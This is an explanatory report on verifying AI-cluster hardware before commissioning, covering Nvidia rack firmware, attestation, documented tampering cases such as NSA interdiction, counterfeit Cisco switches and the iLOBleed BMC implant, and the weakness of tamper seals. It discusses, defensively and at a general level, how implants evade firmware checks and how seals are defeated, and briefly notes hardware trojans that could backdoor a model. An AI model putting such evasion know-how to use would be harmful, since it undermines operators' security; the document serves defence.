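# Verifying the integrity of accelerators, network equipment and firmware before an AI cluster goes into service

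## What is checked before an AI cluster is switched on, and whom are the checks meant to stop?

An AI cluster is a large set of computers wired together to work on one job, usually training an AI model or answering requests from its users. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Before the equipment goes into service, engineers install it, power it up, test it and decide whether to accept it, a process called commissioning. Their tests show whether the machines work, but not whether they are the ones the operator ordered or whether someone altered them on the way.

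An operator can also seal and track shipments, ask the manufacturer for a signed list of the parts in each machine, open machines and inspect them, or buy chips made under controlled conditions. It can have devices prove cryptographically which firmware they run. Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts and controls it, below the operating system. A government could in principle require some of these checks before letting a large facility operate. How useful each check is depends on what is inside the machines and who might want to change it.

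### Inside the rack

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators now in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), though AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. An Nvidia rack is therefore the obvious example. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, the documentation page for the DGX GB200 rack, describes a cabinet with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. Each compute tray is a flat server with four accelerators and two host processors, the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and supply the accelerators with data. It also has four network cards for traffic to the rest of the cluster, two data processing units (network cards with their own processors) for storage and management traffic, and five solid-state drives. The switch trays connect the rack's 72 accelerators to one another over copper.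 Longer links generally run over glass fiber, and each end of a fiber needs an optical module, a plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light and back.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that can power, boot, update and monitor the server remotely. Users of the cluster never see it. BMCs have their own network, which in this rack runs through two switches at the top. Administrators could hardly manage thousands of machines without them. But an intruder who controls a BMC works underneath the operating system, where security software on the server is unlikely to detect them.

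Nearly all of these parts contain their own processor or programmable logic, which needs instructions before any operating system loads. Firmware also lets a manufacturer correct mistakes after the hardware has shipped. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* gives separate firmware versions for the accelerators, the host processors' startup code, the BMC, a second management controller, several programmable logic chips and the network cards, with further sets for the switch trays and the power shelves. In a newer NVIDIA list, the power supplies' firmware depends on which of two suppliers made them. For one switch tray, NVIDIA's manual lists a 225-kilobyte file for a security chip and a 2.3-gigabyte file for the switch's operating system. An operator who verifies only the host's startup code has verified one item out of a dozen or more.

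### The example cluster

The totals below are for a hypothetical facility of 1,400 racks with the GB200 layout. They are calculated by multiplying the figures in the manufacturer's description.

| Part | Per rack | In 1,400 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 100,800 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 25,200 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 12,600 |
| Host processors | 36 | 50,400 |
| Cluster network cards | 72 | 100,800 |
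| Data processing units | 36 | 50,400 |
| BMCs (on compute trays, data processing units and switch trays) | 63 | 88,200 |

At roughly 120 kilowatts each, these racks alone would draw about 168 megawatts. The table leaves out storage, optical modules and the switches between racks, all of which also carry firmware.

The GB200's successor, the GB300, has the same 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, according to Lenovo Press. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, again lists 72 accelerators and 36 host processors per rack. NVIDIA's technical description of the platform gives four accelerators per tray, which makes 18 compute trays, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists nine switch trays. Each switch tray has four switch chips, up from two in the GB200. The Decoder reports that the announced Kyber rack will hold 144 accelerators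 in vertical layers instead of horizontal trays. The same 100,800 accelerators would then fill 700 racks, and the tray counts would need to be recalculated.

### From chip design to the data-center floor

Many companies help make a single compute tray. Nvidia designs the accelerator, using software and some ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. Anyone who could change the design files undetected could change every copy of the chip. TSMC then fabricates the chip, and some foundry staff could alter the circuit, as could whoever makes the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A packaging plant joins the finished silicon to memory from a company such as Micron. Someone could also substitute parts at this stage, though few people have the skill.

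Board assembly is more open to tampering. A contract manufacturer solders the packaged chips to a board along with the BMC and many cheap small parts, some bought through distributors, and loads the first firmware. A dishonest supplier can slip in a fake part, and a worker can add a part or load different firmware. Next, a server maker or integrator fits the tray into a rack, cables it, updates the firmware and tests it, which creates much the same opportunities for tampering. The equipment then passes through carriers, warehouses and customs, where someone can intercept it, alter it and send it on, which is known as interdiction. At the site, installers and the operator's own staff handle the tray. Once commissioning begins and the BMC is on the network, a person with administrator credentials can rewrite firmware without touching the machine.

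The standard lists of threats cover this whole route. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes front companies that pose as legitimate suppliers, interception of genuine hardware, counterfeit certificates and compromise of the design. The Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the US Department of Defense, says the danger continues after delivery, because repairs bring in new parts and returned parts can re-enter the market with an unclear history. The board was writing about weapons systems, which stay in service far longer than accelerators, but clusters also need spare parts.

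The more machines an attacker can reach, the less precisely they can target one customer. A change made at the design stage ends up in every customer's machines, so many people have a chance to find it. Someone who intercepts a truck can alter only a few trays but knows exactly whose they are.

### Four ways a delivered tray can be wrong

Counterfeit parts are the most ordinary problem. A seller relabels a used or inferior component and passes it off as genuine, nearly always to make money. The part may fail early, and it may lack the genuine part's security features. The Defense Science Board also takes the presence of counterfeits in the supply chain as proof that a malicious part could get in the same way.

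When firmware is altered, the hardware is genuine and only the stored code has changed. An attacker doesn't need a factory to do this, only minutes of access to the device or sometimes just network access, and the change doesn't show up in photographs. An implant is a physical component that isn't in the design, added to give an attacker access or control. It leaves the original firmware intact, so a check of that firmware can find nothing wrong, but someone with good photographs of a genuine board might spot it.

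Altered chips, or hardware trojans, have a malicious change in the circuit, even though the package looks right and the firmware is correct. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists ways a trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it, or leak information. The list doesn't show how often such attacks have happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes hardware backdoors as irrelevant to most security situations. It makes an exception for a data center that rival states must both trust, where someone would have to rule out tampering by Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Intel and others.

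None of the four covers unintentional flaws. Complex chips contain them, and an attacker who finds one does not need to tamper with the chip. The Defense Science Board's example is Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips made from 2010 onward. In 2015, researchers published a way to use it to gain control of a computer. A machine with that flaw would have passed any check of whether it matched the order.

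### Who would go to the trouble

Counterfeiters want money and don't care what the cluster computes. More serious attackers want to steal the model, sabotage the cluster's work or keep access for later use. A thief who copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, has the model without paying to train it. The thief needs a way to get the data out of the building, which makes network cards and BMCs more attractive targets than their price suggests. A saboteur doesn't need to get data out, and can spoil a training run, quietly degrade a model or stop machines at a chosen moment. An intruder who wants lasting access can hide code in firmware, where it can survive a wiped disk and a reinstalled operating system, and might leave it idle for years.

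The people who worry most about supply chains are thinking of attacks by states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and list supply-chain compromise as one way in. "SL5" is the top level of a five-level scale by researchers at RAND, a US research institute, who mapped 38 kinds of attack on AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that today's best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5. The draft standard is therefore a target, and most operators will be buying protection against weaker attackers.

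Concern about state attackers extends beyond one task force. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. The panel was small, and several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is probably only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because victims don't notice a competent theft. The same report projects that securing hardware supply chains would take years, so an operator who waits for a confirmed case will start too late.

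### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Several of the checks rely on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash is a short number computed from a file of any length. If one bit of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Two 65-megabyte BMC firmware files can therefore be checked for differences by comparing their 32-byte hashes.

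The manufacturer computes a digital signature from the firmware file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. But a valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is safe. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, and so would malicious firmware signed with a stolen key.

A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It is recorded before that piece runs, because code that is already running could falsify its own record. Each stage of startup therefore measures the next, starting from the root of trust, which is the hardware and first code whose correctness every later check assumes. The GB200's compute and switch trays both have dedicated root-of-trust chips with their own firmware.

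In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and measurements, and a verifier compares them with reference values. These are the manufacturer's signed list of the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. Nvidia supplies such lists as separate files alongside many of its signed firmware bundles. Attestation can miss a corrupted root of trust, which can produce a flawless report, and a change to a chip's circuit, which doesn't alter any firmware hash.

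### Why ordinary commissioning tests miss tampering

In ordinary commissioning, technicians confirm that every part on the order appears in the inventory, bring the firmware to the chosen versions and look for coolant leaks. They then run burn-in, which is hours or days of heavy load meant to make weak parts fail while people with spares are on hand. Next, they run test jobs across many racks to find slow links and accelerators, because one slow component delays all the others in a synchronized training run. Manufacturers build tools for this work. Nvidia's optional Mission Control software checks hardware health and cluster performance, and its Vera Rubin platform adds continuous checks in the accelerators and self-tests for the host processors' cores. These built-in checks are meant to improve reliability, and the datasheet lists them under that heading.

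All these tests check whether equipment behaves as specified, so they miss a well-made alteration that leaves that behavior unchanged. A tray with an implant can still train models at full speed. The inventory can also be wrong, because the firmware itself answers ordinary version queries and, if altered, can return the expected number. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that good malicious insertions in weapons electronics are undetectable until someone triggers them, and may then look like design flaws.

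Sabotage is harder to tell from ordinary failure in a large cluster. If 1% of accelerators failed burn-in (an assumed figure), the example cluster would have 1,008 failed units, and nobody would examine that many forensically. Technicians would swap them and send them back. Half a dozen sabotaged units would go back with the rest, and their replacements would arrive through the same supply chain.

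Diamond and colleagues observed in 2022 that organizations typically accept the origin and integrity of a delivered device without any technical check. They designed their prototype for acceptance testing, after a device arrives and before anyone uses it. This is a sensible time to test because the machine holds no model weights yet, and if it fails, the buyer can still refuse it and only has to ship it back.

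## What tampering with servers and network equipment has been documented?

The best-documented cases came to light through a leak, customs seizures, a failed software upgrade and a series of wiped servers, not through acceptance tests. They involve routers, switches and ordinary servers rather than accelerators, but an AI cluster contains many similar switches and management controllers.

### Interception by the NSA

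The clearest evidence of interdiction comes from a 2010 internal newsletter article by a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target and took them to a secret location. They installed "beacon implants", which later call back to the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. The manager counted these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit.

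One shipment was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. Its beacon called back after several months, and analysts discovered that the company's mobile network ran over the same backbone. They then collected records of who had phoned whom and the callers' locations. Burn-in would have ended long before the beacon called back, so an operator watching the router's traffic during commissioning might have seen nothing.

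This became public because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked agency documents. The security writer Schneier (2015) reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box emerged in May 2014 and that *Der Spiegel* published the fuller text in January 2015. The Syrian case was probably not the only one, since another NSA document, quoted in *Core Secrets*, defines supply-chain operations as interdiction to modify equipment in a target's supply chain.

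It is hard to tell which check would have worked because, as Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* points out, the newsletter named no specific Cisco products and no implant technique. Firmware attestation could have revealed any code the staff loaded, and comparing the board with a genuine one could have revealed any component they added. Shipment tracking might have shown the detour. Seals would have had to withstand people who, according to a photo caption, opened packages "carefully". Cisco responded by shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, which hides the customer's identity from the interceptor. That may work for a router but is unlikely to work for 1,400 racks.

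### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Counterfeiting is far better documented than espionage. Onur Aksoy of Miami ran at least 19 companies and about 25 online storefronts that sold fake Cisco equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). His suppliers in China took older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, and made them look like new, expensive models. They often loaded pirated software and added parts to get around Cisco's checks for licenses and genuine hardware. Aksoy imported tens of thousands of these devices, and his businesses took in over $100 million.

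Many of the counterfeit Cisco devices Aksoy sold failed. His customers included hospitals and schools, and investigators found counterfeits in classified information systems and in platforms supporting F-22 fighters and B-52 bombers. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022. Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters telling him to stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. When agents searched his warehouse in July 2021, they seized another 1,156 devices.

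Factory seals would not have protected Aksoy's customers, because the counterfeiters made the packaging too. Customers who bought only from authorized sellers would have avoided his storefronts. A certificate signed by the manufacturer would also have been harder to fake than a label. The Justice Department describes fraud and unreliable equipment, but doesn't allege that the devices were used to spy on anyone.

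In fall 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its network switches and some stopped working. While arranging replacements, it learned that it had bought counterfeits. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) reports that the security company F-Secure took two of them apart to look for tampering and compared them with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor. The external differences were small, such as brighter white port numbers and slightly misaligned text. Inside, neither counterfeit had the genuine unit's holographic sticker.

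One counterfeit had a small extra circuit on the underside of its processor board, connected to a memory chip. In the other, the forgers had built the same function into a redesigned board and removed the markings from the replacement chip. They had either obtained Cisco's design files or spent heavily to copy the board.

Software checks did not detect either modification. The hash of the software stored on the first switch matched Cisco's copy, and the second switch's startup log showed a valid digital signature. The forgers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the switch's security processor, which is also present in genuine switches, and their additions changed the software only after it had loaded into memory. A measurement taken before the software ran would therefore have found no change. After the upgrade, the switches failed a separate test in Cisco's software that checks whether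 the hardware is genuine.

Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that the forgers had not added a backdoor, but he could not analyze everything because the contents of one replacement chip appeared to be encrypted. The added hardware seems to have had a commercial purpose. Still, it altered running software in equipment a company had bought and installed, and a spy could have used the same position in the supply chain.

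Inspecting these switches side by side with a genuine unit would have exposed them as fakes before installation, but ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered* observes that hardly anyone takes a switch apart to look at the bottom of the board. The same article mentions counterfeit Intel processors and network adapters, so the problem isn't limited to Cisco.

### Attacks on management controllers

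The next two cases concern BMCs. Neither is known to have begun in the supply chain, but both matter for commissioning because they show what attackers do once they reach a BMC and how their tampering can stay hidden.

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in the firmware of iLO, HPE's BMC, and named it iLOBleed. The company had been investigating incidents at Iranian organizations since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The malware wiped the servers' disks at intervals, in case someone reinstalled the operating system. If an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware blocked the update, simulated its progress and then displayed the new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that the attackers had overlooked HPE's redesign of the login page, so infected machines displayed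 a new version number on an old page.

Nobody has publicly established how the malware got in. HPE told customers that the malware exploited an iLO 4 flaw patched in 2017, and that the newer iLO 5 was unaffected. A person claiming to work for Amnpardaz disputed this on HPE's customer forum, in the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The poster said attackers had also compromised fully patched servers, because they could first reinstall an old, vulnerable firmware version. Newer servers could block such downgrades, but only if the administrator turned the protection on. The poster's identity is unconfirmed, but their warning about fake updates agrees with the published analysis.

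Reading the memory chip directly could have revealed the malware, as could attestation based on a root of trust that the malware could not alter. This kind of malware is a particular risk in used, refurbished and repaired servers, because sellers usually clean them only by wiping the disks.

The second case is a flaw in genuine firmware. AMI, a US company, supplies BMC firmware to many server makers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that lets a remote attacker take control of an AMI-based BMC without logging in. The attacker can then alter firmware, install malware or physically damage the server by changing its voltages. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as makers of affected servers. It also lists Nvidia as a user of AMI's BMC products but does not say that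 Nvidia's equipment had this flaw.

On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security and so has an interest in the subject. CISA (2025) cited "evidence of active exploitation" but named no victims or attackers and gave no details. The listing therefore establishes that someone used the flaw, but not whether they rewrote any firmware.

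During commissioning, operators should compare each firmware version with the list of known flaws and install any needed update before connecting the BMC to a wider network. Attestation alone would not detect such a flaw, because the vulnerable firmware is genuine. Some operators don't take even the simpler precaution of keeping BMCs off the public internet. *Lights Out*, a 2026 survey by Moore, found 83,659 that were reachable from it.

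### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers sending restricted chips to China. *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), Maritime Professional's reprint of the full report, cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice and five more in the server supply chain who said they knew of it. The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of these people said that one 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had trackers on the boxes, inside the packaging and inside the servers.

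No agency confirmed the report. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and Dell said it was unaware of any such program. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An affidavit in a smuggling case offers some support for the report. In it, investigators quoted a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for trackers on servers with Nvidia H200 chips, but this proves only that the smugglers expected trackers. There is also a documented precedent from 1985, when US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it under a search warrant.

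If the Reuters account is right, someone can put a foreign object inside an AI server without halting its shipment. Reuters' sources didn't know who installed the trackers or where on the route, and the shipper may sometimes have agreed to it. A tracker also doesn't need to connect to the server's electronics, so these cases don't show that anyone can add an implant to an AI server without leaving traces. Physical inspection found some of the trackers. Two resellers in China said they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and another person had seen videos of resellers removing them.

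### The dispute over Supermicro

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering remains unproven. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had tiny spy chips added to server boards from Supermicro, a California company that often used Chinese contractors to make its boards. According to the article, agents pressured or bribed factory managers, and Apple and Amazon found the chips. All three companies denied the report. An Apple executive wrote to Congress that the company's investigations contradicted "every consequential assertion" in the article, according to Dark Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS*.

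Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which drew on interviews with more than 50 people, most of them anonymous. The article made three claims about Supermicro equipment, and each should be judged separately.

Bloomberg's claim about a firmware update has the most support. It reported that in 2014 Intel traced a breach of its network to an update downloaded from Supermicro's website. Intel confirmed that it had dealt with a problem in "non-Intel software on two systems" that year and said it lost no data. Supermicro said only that an Intel employee had raised a question it couldn't verify, and that it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. If Bloomberg's account is correct, checking the update's signature before installing it could have caught the tampering, unless the attackers had obtained the signing key.

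Bloomberg's second claim is that in 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of Supermicro servers sending data about its networks to China. Six former officials said investigators traced this to code hidden in the servers' startup firmware. The same code turned up in servers from different factories, which suggested that someone had inserted it during design. The NSA said it could not confirm that the incident occurred. Attestation would probably have missed such code, because a manufacturer that unknowingly ships altered firmware will also sign reference values that match it. In Bloomberg's account, network monitoring caught the servers when a security team noticed them behaving strangely.

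The claim about added chips has the weakest support. Four people spoke on the record about it, including Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, and Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, but all four were passing on what officials or colleagues had told them. Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has reported finding a malicious chip on a Supermicro board. Supermicro (2021) said it had never found one either, even after hiring an outside firm to investigate. The company did not answer Bloomberg's question about who had chosen the samples for that investigation.

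Bloomberg never retracted either story, but it didn't produce a chip. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) asked why no spy chip had appeared in public in more than two years. He quoted the security researcher Matt Tait, who objected that the allegation was too serious to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". After the first story, Schneier (2018) had similarly argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that a photograph would have surfaced if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, and that a spy had easier ways to add a backdoor.

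A less familiar allegation in the 2021 article concerns Lenovo laptops. Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a Marine Corps network center in Iraq, testified in a 2010 criminal case that laptops sold to the US military had a chip on the motherboard that recorded data and sent it to China. Court testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, and three former officials supported his account. Lenovo said the military had never told it of any such problem. Here too, the evidence includes only descriptions of the chip.

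The obvious test for an added component is to compare the suspect board with a known good one, but this requires having a good one. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft security executive, said Air Force officials had told him that the Supermicro chip was part of the board as built. If so, the buyer's reference board might contain the same chip.

### China's questions about Nvidia

In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips that would allow remote access or control. Nvidia had designed the H20, an accelerator, for the Chinese market. The White House and both houses of Congress had proposed requiring US chip companies to add location verification to their products, and China had criticized the idea. Nvidia strongly denied having put in any backdoor, and the Reuters report doesn't describe any that the regulator had found.

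A backdoor designed by Nvidia would also be a different problem from tampering with a delivery, because it would be present in every genuine H20. The chip would pass any comparison with Nvidia's own certificates, reference values or sample boards. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer needs independent analysis of the chip and its firmware.

### How common is tampering?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often equipment is tampered with. Counterfeiting is common enough that one seller supplied tens of thousands of fake devices. Attackers have altered BMC firmware in real incidents, and an NSA newsletter shows that a capable state can intercept equipment repeatedly. The public evidence that chips have been added or altered for spying consists of testimony and disputed reporting. Researchers have built malicious chips in laboratories, but this shows only that such chips are possible.

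There may be few known cases because attackers rarely bother with chips. Schneier argues that they have easier methods, and exploiting the AMI flaw is one. But, as with stolen model weights, victims may not notice, or they may notice and keep quiet. The Syrian operation became public through a leak at least four years after it happened, and the F-Secure switches worked normally until someone upgraded them.

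The lack of a confirmed spy chip is decent evidence against tampering on the scale Bloomberg described, but very poor evidence about whether a state has altered a few machines for one customer. For illustration, if we assume each tampered shipment had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, 50 such shipments would have about a 60% chance of producing no public case, while 500 would have less than a 1% chance. An AI developer worried about theft of its model weights has to think mainly about tampering with a few machines.

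For an operator with a limited budget, it makes sense to start by checking who sold the equipment and what firmware it runs, since most of the proven cases involve one or the other. Those checks aren't enough on their own, because the first switch F-Secure examined contained an unmodified copy of Cisco's software and an extra circuit that changed it.

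## How can an operator tell that what arrived is what was ordered?

An operator has three kinds of evidence about a delivery: who sold it, what happened to it on the way, and what the machines report about their own parts when switched on.

### Keeping counterfeits out of the order

Buying only from authorized sellers would have protected Onur Aksoy's customers. An operator can easily do this when ordering 1,400 new racks, but it is harder for spare parts, which the operator may need urgently after the manufacturer has stopped selling them.

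Diamond and colleagues list other precautions. US government bodies can consult the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which holds information on suspected counterfeit parts. Buyers with enough resources can examine a supplier's manufacturing practices, spot-check deliveries or ask for certificates of conformity, which are the supplier's declarations that the goods meet the specification. But the exchange program only helps with counterfeits that someone has already reported, and a dishonest seller can forge a certificate.

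Spot checks are likely to catch a bad batch but can easily miss targeted tampering. Suppose 5% of the example cluster's 25,200 compute trays contained a counterfeit part, and examiners always recognized it. A random sample of 100 trays would then include at least one bad tray about 99% of the time. If someone had altered only six trays, the same sample would include one of them about 2% of the time. Even a sample of 2,520 trays would miss all six more than half the time.

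An easier check is to look for duplicate serial numbers. A counterfeiter may copy one genuine label onto many units, and two of them may end up in the same delivery. The asset database in Diamond and colleagues' project did not allow the same identifier to be registered twice. An operator can also ask the manufacturer whether it shipped units with those serial numbers to that seller, which would expose invented numbers and some copied ones.

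### How well seals work

A security seal is meant to leave evidence that someone opened a container, not to keep them out. The factory closes a crate with a numbered seal and sends the number to the buyer separately. Staff at the loading dock then compare the numbers and check the seal for damage. Tamper-evident packaging works in a similar way. Some tape, for example, leaves a printed pattern on the box when someone peels it off. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to open it and then restore or replace it well enough that the inspector doesn't notice.

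The best-known independent tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's teams at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and, later, Argonne. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported on 244 designs, the most expensive of which cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. His team found a way to defeat every one with low-tech tools. For the fastest attack on each seal, one practiced person needed a median of 43 seconds and a mean of 1.4 minutes. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5.

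Spending more on a seal barely slowed an intruder, adding an average of 0.3 seconds per extra dollar. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, say that more than half of these seals were in use for critical applications and that 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards.

The success rate is less reliable than it sounds because few of the 393 attacks were tested. The team tested 7% in blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% informally. For 52%, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own experience. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), an earlier Los Alamos report, also found that every seal tested could be defeated quickly, but it came from the same laboratory, so it isn't independent confirmation.

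Johnston largely blames how people use seals. He found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and these more often involved how seals are installed and inspected than the seals themselves. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks, handle samples of attacked seals and practice. In 2002, Johnston and colleagues reported that users almost never adopted such countermeasures.

Without that training, even specialists do badly. At a 2006 symposium on security seals, 71 tamper-detection experts took part in a test of tamper-evident packaging that a college student had tampered with using only low-tech methods. According to Johnston and Warner, the experts' results were statistically the same as random guessing. A warehouse crew busy unloading a truck is unlikely to do better, although a crate of servers differs from a consumer package.

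Seals are still worth using on AI equipment because they cost little, expose careless intruders and force careful ones to prepare. A broken seal is a good reason to stop and investigate. Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that being able to defeat a seal doesn't mean the whole security program has failed. But an intact seal is only weak evidence that nobody opened the crate.

### Random patterns and sensors

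A forger can reprint a serial number but would find it much harder to reproduce a random pattern. A manufacturer could, for instance, cover a tray's screws with glitter varnish, photograph the varnish and send the picture to the buyer separately from the tray. When the tray arrives, the buyer takes a second photograph and flips quickly between the two on a screen, which makes any speck that has moved appear to jump.

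Johnston and Warner built a seal on this principle from a box of beads. They called it cheap, reusable and difficult to defeat, but it was their own design, so someone else would need to test it. Loose beads might also shift on a truck without any tampering. Varnish avoids that problem, but it protects only the screw or seam it covers.

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives an intruder time to remove the evidence or fit a counterfeit. Johnston and Warner's "anti-evidence" seal instead stores a secret when someone installs it and erases the secret when it detects an opening, using sensors that can cover a whole container. If the buyer can read the correct secret on arrival, the seal has detected no opening. An intruder has no evidence to remove and can't make a convincing replacement without knowing the secret.

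One of their prototypes needed about $6 of parts. They acknowledged difficulties including battery life, control of the secrets, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors. False alarms would be a particular problem in freight, since trucks vibrate and temperatures change. The prototypes date from 2010, so their figures are a poor guide to what a modern sensing enclosure can do.

Some machines have a simpler sensor built in. Dell's page for the *PowerEdge XE9780L*, an AI server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, lists chassis intrusion detection. In Diamond and colleagues' project, an HP laptop disabled itself when someone removed its cover, and an administrator had to unlock it. For deliveries, it matters whether the sensor also records openings while the machine is unplugged.

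### Tracking, hidden buyers and sealed racks

Tracked custody is a record of who held a shipment, where and for how long. It usually combines signatures at each handover with a location tracker. Altering a machine takes much longer than defeating a seal, so an unexplained six-hour stop deserves more attention than a scuffed label. A detour like those in the NSA's interceptions could show up in the record as a delay or a change of route.

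An intruder who legitimately handles the freight can tamper with it without a detour, because goods may wait for days in a warehouse or at customs. Trackers can also report a false position, and Johnston and Warner say their team was the first to show how easily someone can feed a GPS receiver false signals. They add that a live alarm is pointless unless someone can respond immediately. They would replace it with an occasional "all OK" code whose correct value changes over time, so that anyone monitoring the shipment would notice if an intruder blocked the radio signal, which would silence an ordinary alarm.

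An operator can also try to hide which crates are its own. It can use decoy addresses like Cisco's, order through an intermediary, or ask the manufacturer to pick the units from general stock just before shipping. All these methods suit spare parts better than 1,400 racks. Export rules may also require the seller to know who the end user is.

An intermediary also adds another company that handles the equipment, and can weaken the manufacturer's guarantee. Dell's *How to Use Secured Component Verification (on Cloud)*, which covers its PCs, limits the verification service to 30 days from receipt. If a reseller takes delivery, the 30 days apply to the reseller, and Dell accepts no responsibility for checking components after the machine leaves the reseller. A server buyer should check for similar terms.

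For a large cluster, sealing complete racks at the integrator's factory is more practical than sealing each tray. In the example cluster, staff would have 1,400 racks to inspect instead of 37,800 compute and switch trays. The integrator can finish its tests, record every serial number, photograph the rack and seal the doors and panels while a representative of the buyer watches. The seals can reveal tampering during shipping, but not changes made to a tray before the rack was sealed, including any made by the integrator.

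### The NSA's acceptance test

The operator has to switch the machines on to check their contents. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes an automated test for this, which the buyer's receiving department runs.

Preparation for the test begins with the purchase contract, because the buyer may have to order two things the test needs. The first is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds cryptographic keys. On servers it is typically an add-on. The second is a platform certificate, a manufacturer-signed record that ties a machine to its model, serial number and list of components. Some manufacturers include it and others sell it as an option. The contract should also state that a device that fails the test counts as defective.

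When a machine arrives, the receiving department takes these steps:

1. Connect it to an isolated network, so that a compromised machine can't reach the others. The NSA suggests this step but doesn't insist on it.
2. Confirm that Secure Boot is on. With this setting, the startup firmware checks the signature on each program before loading it, including the first part of the operating system.
3. Confirm that the TPM is enabled and active.
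4. Check the manufacturer's signature on the platform certificate.
5. Compare the components listed in the certificate with those in the machine.
6. Return any machine that fails as defective. On the others, apply the recommended firmware settings, such as passwords and the order in which the machine looks for an operating system.

Secure Boot and the TPM are mostly preconditions for steps 4 and 5, which connect the delivery to the order. Secure Boot can block an unsigned program, but having it turned on doesn't show that the firmware doing the checking is genuine. An active TPM shows only that the machine can protect keys and sign with them.

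The NSA wants buyers to test every device but accepts random samples until they have automated the testing. Sampling is a reasonable way to start, but it would probably miss a handful of altered trays.

Returning a failed machine makes sense when the factory has fitted the wrong memory. But if the operator suspects tampering, the machine is evidence and should stay in a locked room until someone has examined it.

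### How a platform certificate is tied to one machine

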